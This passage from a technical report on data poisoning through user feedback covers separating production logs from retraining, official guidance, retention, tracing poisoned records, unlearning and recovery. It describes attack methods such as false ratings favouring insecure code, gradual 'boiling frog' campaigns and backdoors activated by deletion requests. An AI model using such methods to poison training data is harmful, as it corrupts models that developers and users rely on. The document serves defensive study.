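The developer can restore some protection by allowing each account only one record per topic in the finished dataset. On the rarest topic, the attacker then needs 100 accounts instead of five. On the topic with a 1% sample, the cap only raises the number from 500 to about 550, because the sample has just an 18% chance of including any of an account's 20 ratings and rarely includes more than one.

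The cap also removes honest data. If 45 specialists supplied the 900 honest ratings on the rare topic, it leaves only 45 of them. An attacker with five accounts still supplies a tenth of the records, so the cap does not help if the attack depends on the share of records that are poisoned.

### Four degrees of separation

Developers can separate logs from training more or less strictly.

| Use of production logs | What an outsider can influence through feedback | Main cost |
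|---|---|---|
| No reuse | Nothing in the training data | The developer must learn about new uses in other ways |
| Only to find weaknesses, for which people write new examples | Which subjects the developer works on | Staff time |
| Reuse after quarantine and promotion | A limited number of training records | Delay, review and discarded data |
| Automatic reuse | Any record that passes the automatic checks | Faults and attacks spread as fast as improvements |

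A developer who never reuses logs can still train on poisoned data from other sources. Pliny's attack on DeepSeek, for example, came through public code. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main way to compromise a model, both in initial training on large amounts of text and in later stages, including preference tuning.

Production logs keep much of their value when developers use them only to find a model's weaknesses. Suppose a bank's logs show that its assistant often misunderstands questions about joint accounts. Staff write 300 new questions with correct answers, and the bank trains the assistant on those, so no customer's words or ratings enter the training data. Attackers can still flood the bank with complaints about correct answers, which wastes staff time and might persuade a staff member that the answers are wrong.

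Writing the 300 examples takes 50 hours at ten minutes each, so this approach suits narrow, important subjects better than general improvements in tone or helpfulness. The bank could save time by having a language model write the examples from logged conversations, but that model's prompt would then contain customers' text, which an attacker could use to influence the examples.

A developer can also handle different kinds of records differently. The Qwen Team's feedback came from senior engineers at the company, which can identify them and hold them responsible, so a short quarantine might be enough for such data. For public ratings of answers about medicines, using the logs only to find weaknesses would be safer, since few users can tell whether the answers are right.

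The NCSC describes another option, in which a model learns on a user's own device and the changes stay there. A false rating then affects only the copy that received it. However, the copies' behavior gradually diverges, and the developer cannot test them all.

### The case for a faster loop

Separating production logs from retraining data delays model updates, which can make a system less secure. The NCSC defines *continual learning* as any change in a model's behaviour caused by data from live use, and writes that it can be a crucial part of keeping a system secure. It lets developers correct drift and mistaken predictions, and it makes attacks harder because the model keeps changing. If a spam campaign lasts three days and users' reports spend two weeks in quarantine, the first reports reach training eleven days after the campaign has ended.

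A company can avoid some of this delay, because it does not have to retrain a model to act on a report. While the report waits in quarantine, the company can block the sender the same day with a rule that an operator can later delete. This works for a known sender or piece of malware, but much less well when a coding assistant has started to misuse a new programming library, because no simple rule would correct the mistake.

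Engineering guidance also favours automation. SE-ML's *Automate Feedback Loops Between Production Monitoring and Training Pipelines*, part of a catalogue of good machine learning practices, notes that engineers can predict little about how a model will behave in live use. Without an automated loop, people often intervene too late to prevent a decline in performance. In the recommended loop, the monitoring system flags unusual inputs, uncertain predictions and users' corrections, and sends them to a queue for review or labelling. Software checks the format, removes duplicates and compares the new data with the existing training set. Retraining starts automatically once there is enough labelled data, and the new model must pass a full evaluation before release.

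The SE-ML procedure is closer to quarantine and promotion than its title suggests. The main difference is that nobody has to approve a batch. Two of the steps also create openings for an attacker. SE-ML recommends labelling high-confidence cases automatically, which would pass on any mistake the labelling system makes confidently. And if retraining starts after a set number of unusual inputs, an attacker can choose when to trigger it by sending them.

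Quarantine would rule out Cursor's current method, which depends on fresh feedback. With a release every five hours, feedback held for two weeks would be 67 versions old. A slower loop may be less of a problem in future, because Jackson and colleagues expect Composer to work on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours or less often to judge a complete result. They expect this feedback to be less frequent but clearer.

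They are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. A model that learns from one company's 200 programmers would get more relevant data than one that learns from everybody. But each of those programmers would have far more influence over it, and so would anyone who took over one of their accounts.

A fast loop is easiest to justify when users notice faults quickly and a bad version can do only limited harm, as when an autocomplete tool suggests the wrong variable name. Neither condition holds for a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a rare medicine, so a two-week delay seems acceptable there. But one model may do both kinds of work, as when a coding assistant fixes a typing error in one request and writes a login system in the next. The developer would then have to sort the feedback by subject before deciding which records can skip quarantine, and would misclassify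 some of them.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have compared a separated pipeline with an unseparated one under the same attack. The case for separation therefore rests on analysis of what attackers could do and on tests of individual parts of the pipeline. Hillel's attack worked better with direct access to the training set than through ratings, which supports strict control over who can write to the training set. The WAPP firewall did better with several checks together than with almost any one alone. Neither result shows how much a complete pipeline would reduce successful attacks, or how much less the model would improve.

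A direct test looks feasible with small open models. Researchers could give copies of one model the same stream of real feedback, with the same poison mixed in, and retrain one copy under each of the four degrees of separation. They would need to measure the attack's success, each copy's general quality, and how soon each copy recovered from an ordinary fault. The attacker would also need to be free to adapt to each pipeline. Otherwise the experiment would probably overstate the value of quarantine, because a fixed burst of false ratings is easier to catch than a gradual campaign.

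### Official advice and European law

Most official texts on the subject are advisory. NIST describes AI 100-2 as voluntary guidance. It considers targeted poisoning notoriously difficult to defend against, and suggests access controls, data validation and records of a dataset's origin to reduce the risk. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages organisations to review the guidance that CISA wrote with the NSA.

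That joint guidance goes further than NIST on feedback. The NSA and its partners want developers to protect user feedback to the same standard as training data and to retest the model whenever they introduce new feedback. They also recommend cleaning the data before every training run and keeping a signed, append-only record of changes. The guidance does not rule out training on production logs, and it recommends regular updates with current data.

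Their advice on telling drift from an attack is less convincing. They write that gradual changes more likely indicate drift, and abrupt ones an attempt to compromise the model. This may be true on average, but Rubinstein's Boiling Frog attack succeeded because it was gradual. An operator who treated all gradual change as drift and retrained on current data would be doing what such an attacker wants.

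The most detailed requirements come from a European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (December 2025), from the telecommunications standards body ETSI. It followed the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which the government intended as the basis for a global ETSI standard. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the ETSI standard. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The requirements bind only organisations that choose to follow the standard or must do so under a law or contract.

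The standard requires developers to repeat their data checks whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. Those who offer access to a model through an API, an interface for other companies' software, must protect it against attacks, for example with rate limits that make rapid poisoning harder. Operators must also tell users how their data will be used, including whether it will be used to retrain models. The standard recommends but does not require other measures, such as searching logs for signs of poisoning, listing user feedback among the sources of training data, and repeating security tests after a major update.

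ETSI also requires separate environments for developing and tuning models, in which each person or program has only the access it needs. According to the standard's explanation, training data from non-public sources must be present only in the training and development environments. This keeps such data from leaking out but does not forbid developers from copying production logs into those environments. A company could probably meet the standard while automatically reusing its logs for training, provided it repeated the required checks each time.

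Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers both feedback loops and poisoning in high-risk AI systems, such as those companies use to select job applicants. If such a system continues to learn after its release, the provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. Providers must also protect high-risk systems against outsiders who try to alter how these systems behave. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

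A separated pipeline would be one plausible way to comply with Article 15. The article does not prescribe quarantine, promotion or a separate log store, and phrases such as "where appropriate" leave providers considerable choice. It is less clear whether a system "continues to learn" if its provider retrains it offline once a month and releases each result as a new version. The duty to resist poisoning applies whether or not such a system counts as continuing to learn.

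These duties have not yet taken effect. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law postponed the Act's high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. General chatbots and coding assistants mostly fall outside both groups, so Article 15 would not usually apply to the kind of feedback training that Cursor and OpenAI have described.

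## Retention, tracing and recovery after poisoning

Restoring an old model does not remove poison from the data a developer will train on next. Suppose a developer retrains a coding assistant on users' ratings, and in month 1 an attacker submits 300 false ratings in favour of code that skips the certificate check. In month 4 the developer notices that the assistant is writing such code and restores the clean model from month 0. In month 5 the developer retrains as usual on the last twelve months of logs, and the fault comes back because the logs still contain the 300 ratings.

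The poisoned records stay inside the twelve-month window until month 13, so a developer who retrains monthly would train on them up to nine more times after the rollback. AWS advises developers to keep versions of both their training data and their models so that they can recover from poisoning. The developer in this example kept versions only of its models.

Deleting the 300 ratings in month 4 might not be enough either, because by then the developer may have made other things from them.

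| Month | What the developer made | What it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A new assistant and a new reward model | Logs that included the 300 false ratings |
| 3 | 40,000 labels | The reward model's scores for logged answers |
| 3 | 2,000 example answers for fine-tuning | The new assistant's best-scoring answers |
| 4 | The next assistant | The labels and the examples |

A search for the attacker's accounts will not find these 42,000 derived records, because the attacker wrote none of them. A content filter may also miss them, as happened in Draganov's experiments. The goblin references in OpenAI's models likewise persisted into GPT-5.5.

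Honest users can also reinforce the poisoned behavior. Between months 2 and 4, programmers received code without the certificate check, saw that it ran, and kept it. Their feedback was sincere and came from ordinary accounts, but it rewarded the same omission as the false ratings.

Most of the derived records are probably harmless, since the reward model has learned to misjudge only one kind of code. The developer can regenerate them instead of deleting them all. The developer has to train a new reward model without the 300 ratings, then use it to rescore the same logged answers, and then generate new example answers from a clean assistant. If the developer uses the old reward model to choose the new examples, the fault may return.

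### Deleting a record and removing its effect

Deleting a record from the logs keeps it out of future training but does not change a model that has already learned from it. Privacy law raises the same problem. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld note in *Hard to Forget* that the right to erasure covers the data an organisation holds and, under strict interpretations, models trained on that data.

Removing one record's effect from a model is hard because each training update builds on all the earlier ones. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) sets a strict standard for removal, requiring the procedure to produce the same distribution of models as training without the record. Retraining from scratch without the record meets this standard but requires a lot of computation for a large model.

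### How long to keep each kind of record

Keeping logs for a long time leaves old poisoned data available for training and exposes more private conversations if someone steals the logs. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, an organisation may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires, but the law does not set a number of days.

Deleting logs early destroys evidence. If the time between an attack and its discovery averages three months and follows an exponential distribution (an assumption, since nobody publishes such figures), the chance that the logs have gone by the time anyone looks for them is

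$$P(\text{gone})=e^{-T/3},$$

where $T$ is the retention period in months. That is 72% for one month, 37% for three, 14% for six and 2% for twelve. Early deletion does not even guarantee that the poison is gone, because a copy may survive in a training dataset that no longer shows who submitted it.

A single retention period cannot solve both problems, but separate stores can come close. The periods below are illustrative.

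| Store | How long to keep it | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | 60 days | Staff who run the service, but no training job |
| Promoted datasets | As long as any model trained on them is in use, plus a year | Training jobs for current versions, investigators for old ones |
| Investigation copies | Until the case closes | Named investigators |
| Model snapshots | Two years | Staff who release or restore models |
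| Block list | As long as any copy of the blocked data might exist | Training jobs can check it, and changes need two people |

The developer can delete raw logs after 60 days because only records promoted to the retraining data can have changed a model. If it promotes a 1% sample, it can delete the other 99% of conversations then. This loses the attacker's unpromoted ratings, which might have helped to identify the accounts involved. Keeping a stripped record for a year, with an account code, date, subject and rating but no text, would preserve part of that evidence. The record would still be personal data if the developer could link the code to a person.

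Promoted datasets should also include each record's account code and date, stored where training jobs cannot read them. Without the account codes, an investigator who finds the 300 ratings cannot tell whether they came from one person or from 300.

Snapshots have to go back further than the longest time poisoning is likely to stay undetected. In the example, a developer who kept only the two latest versions of the assistant would have no clean version to restore in month 4. Old snapshots also carry a privacy risk, since models can memorise parts of their training data.

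The block list prevents the failure in month 5. It contains the identifiers and hashes of the 300 ratings and of everything derived from them. Before training starts, each job compares its data with the list and stops if it finds a match. A single check at promotion could miss data that an engineer later restores from a backup or takes from an analyst's old copy. Changing even one space in a record changes its hash, so the job should standardise the text before hashing it and check identifiers too. The list also needs protection, because anyone who can add to it can keep honest feedback out of every future model.

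### Tracing a fault to its records

Investigators often have a bad output but don't know which records caused it. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a method for classifiers that starts from one misclassified input $x_a$ and the wrong label $y_a$ the model gave it. The method estimates how each training record affects the model's weights, and sorts the records into two clusters with different effects. It then makes the model unlearn one cluster and tries the misclassified input again. The cluster counts as innocent if

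$$\ell(F(x_a),y_a)\ge \ell(F^-(x_a),y_a).$$

Here $F$ is the original model, $F^-$ is the model without the cluster, and $\ell$ is the loss, which is small when a model is confident in the wrong label. If the model is at least as confident in that label without the cluster, the cluster did not cause the mistake. In one test on small photographs, the loss was 0.09 for the original model, 0.02 without an innocent cluster and 6.91 without a poisoned one. The method sets the innocent cluster aside, divides the remaining records and repeats until it cannot divide them further.

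The researchers tested the method on six attacks against image and malware classifiers. At least 98.4% of the records it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned records. In a test with about 5,000 poisoned images among 50,000, it missed about 55 and wrongly flagged about 25 clean ones. Tracing took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor. On a large image collection, an older approach that estimates each record's influence separately had not finished after 15 days on four processors.

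Poisoned records that the tracing method misses may matter little. In an attack on a face recognition system, with eyeglasses as the trigger, the method missed about 3% of the poisoned photographs. Removing only those photographs lowered the attack's success by 0.08%, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 1.02%.

Attackers who tried to evade the method mostly weakened their own attacks. In one test, they made poisoned images affect the model more like harmless ones. Even when this had reduced the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%, 95.9% of the records the method flagged were poisoned.

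The results are strong, but the method needs the complete training data, which a company with short retention may have deleted. It also identifies records rather than people. Shan and colleagues warn of a "false flag" attack, in which someone constructs a misclassified input that the method wrongly traces to an innocent supplier. They want reliable records of where data came from and a human check before anyone acts on an accusation.

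Poisoning is harder to trace in chatbots trained on feedback because a slanted answer has no single wrong label to start from. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) argues that earlier tracing methods do not carry over to models that complete code, partly because developers do not keep the gradients, the adjustments calculated during training. This objection applies most clearly to methods that rely on stored gradients. Shan's method instead calculates gradients from the finished model, though this would take far more computation for a large language model than for an image classifier.

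Some methods trace contributors instead of records. In federated learning, users' devices train on their own data and send back only changes to the model. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) look for the devices responsible after an attack. According to *Beware What You Autocomplete*, such studies typically assume that the operator stored gradient information during training, so tracing contributors also depends on what the operator chose to retain.

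### Training in separable parts

A developer who expects to remove data later can train in a way that reduces the computation needed to remove it. Bourtoule and colleagues divide the training data into separate *shards* and train one model on each. The models vote on every answer. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

They also divide each shard into slices, add the slices one after another, and save the model before adding each new slice. Retraining can then start from the last model saved before the record was added. Similarly, the developer in the example can resume from the month-0 snapshot and repeat only the later training, without the bad batch.

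With 20 shards of 50 slices each, unlearning was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 requests on a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large and varied image collection, unlearning was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model had too little data. Starting from an already trained model reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points.

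Bourtoule and colleagues designed the method for privacy requests and set poisoning aside, since their guarantee is stricter than a poisoned model needs. Poisoning also tends to involve more records. If $k$ records fall at random into $S$ shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

$$S\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^k\right].$$

With 20 shards, one record affects one shard, ten affect about eight, and 60 affect about 19. The 300 false ratings would almost certainly affect all 20, so sharding would save nothing. This fits the finding that sharding helps only while there are fewer than three requests per shard.

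Dividing the data by month would put all 300 ratings in one shard, and the models trained on the other shards could outvote the affected model. An attacker could defeat this defense by spreading the ratings over a year. Voting also works much better for classifiers than for chatbots, because chatbots rarely write the same answer twice. Saved snapshots therefore seem more practical than shards for a large language model.

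### Why unlearning is not yet a repair

*Approximate unlearning* adjusts a finished model to imitate the effect of retraining with a fraction of the computation. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight such methods under favourable conditions. Each method received an exact list of the poisoned records and could use up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. The models were an image classifier and GPT-2, a small language model that the researchers trained to judge film reviews. No method removed every kind of poison.

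The simplest method, continued training on the clean data, worked well against poison meant to lower overall accuracy. With 1,250 poisoned images among 50,000, the classifier's accuracy was 69.6%. Continued training raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for a model retrained without the poison. But continued training typically failed against attacks on particular images, even when overall accuracy recovered.

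Other methods damaged the model. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training on the poisoned records, reduced the classifier to random guessing in the same test. It worked better against attacks on particular images, but not on GPT-2.

The researchers also devised a test for influence that remains after unlearning. They added random noise to some training images, kept a copy of the noise, and later measured how strongly the model still depended on it. A score of zero means no dependence. For one method applied to the image classifier, the size of the score was 0.346 before unlearning and 0.234 afterwards, so about two thirds of the dependence remained. Most of the methods had appeared to work under a standard privacy test, which checks whether a record seems to have been in a model's training data.

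Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. The first is that poisoned records move a model further than clean ones do, so undoing their effect takes more training than the budget allows. The second is that poisoned records move the model in a direction that clean data hardly affects, so training on more clean data does little to move it back.

If the second explanation is right, later honest feedback may not remove the poison. In Souly's experiments, later clean examples removed a backdoor almost completely. But in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) found that poison could survive later training. They poisoned 0.1% of the text used in the initial training of language models with up to 7 billion parameters, then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. Three of four attacks still had a measurable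 effect, including one that made models favour a chosen product. The fourth, which was meant to get past safety training, did not persist. Clean training evidently removes some poison, but a developer has to test for the particular fault.

Later work on unlearning has been inconclusive. *MUBox* (2025) compared methods on an image classifier and found that their success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method worked with 2,500 mislabelled images but failed to maintain the model's accuracy with 5,000.

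All these tests assume that the developer has found all the poison. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) discusses the more realistic case in which the developer has found only a fraction $\gamma$ of it. If the developer finds 210 of the 300 false ratings, $\gamma$ is 0.7, and even full retraining will include the other 90. If the attack depends on the number of poisoned records, 90 may be enough to restore much of the fault. Full retraining is therefore no longer the ideal standard for judging other methods.

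*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) presents a method for removing a trigger from a trained model when the developer has identified only some of the poisoned data. The method lowered the average loss of accuracy to 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. It could serve as a stopgap while investigators look for the rest of the poisoned data.

Removing data can activate an attack. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes a scheme in which the attacker submits poisoned records together with others that cancel their effect, so that the model looks normal. The attacker then asks the company to delete the cancelling records. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes a similar attack that activates a backdoor through a series of deletion requests. A company that must honour deletion requests can repeat its tests after each round of deletions, as it would after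 adding data.

### Recovering from an attack

In month 4, the developer should first stop promotion and automatic retraining for the assistant, the reward model and the monitors, because every new version trained during the investigation would add derived records to find.

Investigators next preserve the evidence by copying the promoted datasets, snapshots and provenance records, and by suspending deletion of any raw logs they need. The raw logs from month 1 have already expired, but those from the past 60 days may show activity by the same accounts. Restoring the old model before making these copies could overwrite some of the evidence.

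The developer then uses lineage to find everything affected. A program starts from the 300 ratings and marks every dataset that contains them, every model trained on those datasets, and every label or answer those models produced. It repeats this until it finds nothing new. People could do this by hand for two assistants and a reward model. A company that releases a version every five hours would have about 430 versions to check after 90 days, so it has to record lineage automatically at each training run.

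If nobody has found the bad batch yet, the snapshots can help date it. The developer tests the middle version for the fault, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Nine tests are enough for 430 versions if the fault persists once it appears. If the fault grows slowly, this search will give a date that is too late, so it is safer to restore a version from well before the earliest version that fails. An older version may have faults of its own, as did the one OpenAI restored after the GPT-4o update. The developer should also check that the restored model includes recent security fixes.

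Once the old assistant is back in service, the developer adds the batch and its descendants to the block list, closes the accounts that submitted it, and rebuilds the derived data in order. The developer then retrains from the month-0 snapshot. If the investigators can't identify the batch, they may have to discard all the feedback from months 1 to 4, including honest corrections.

The retrained model must then pass trusted tests, including one for this fault. If the restored assistant omits the certificate check in 5% of answers, that test needs thousands of prompts. With only 400, a leftover effect of two or three percentage points could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

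Training twins from the month-0 snapshot, with and without the cleaned feedback from months 1 to 4, can reveal poison that the investigators missed. If the twins trained on that feedback consistently skip the certificate check more often than those trained without it, some poison probably remains in it, and the developer should keep the restored model in service while the search continues.
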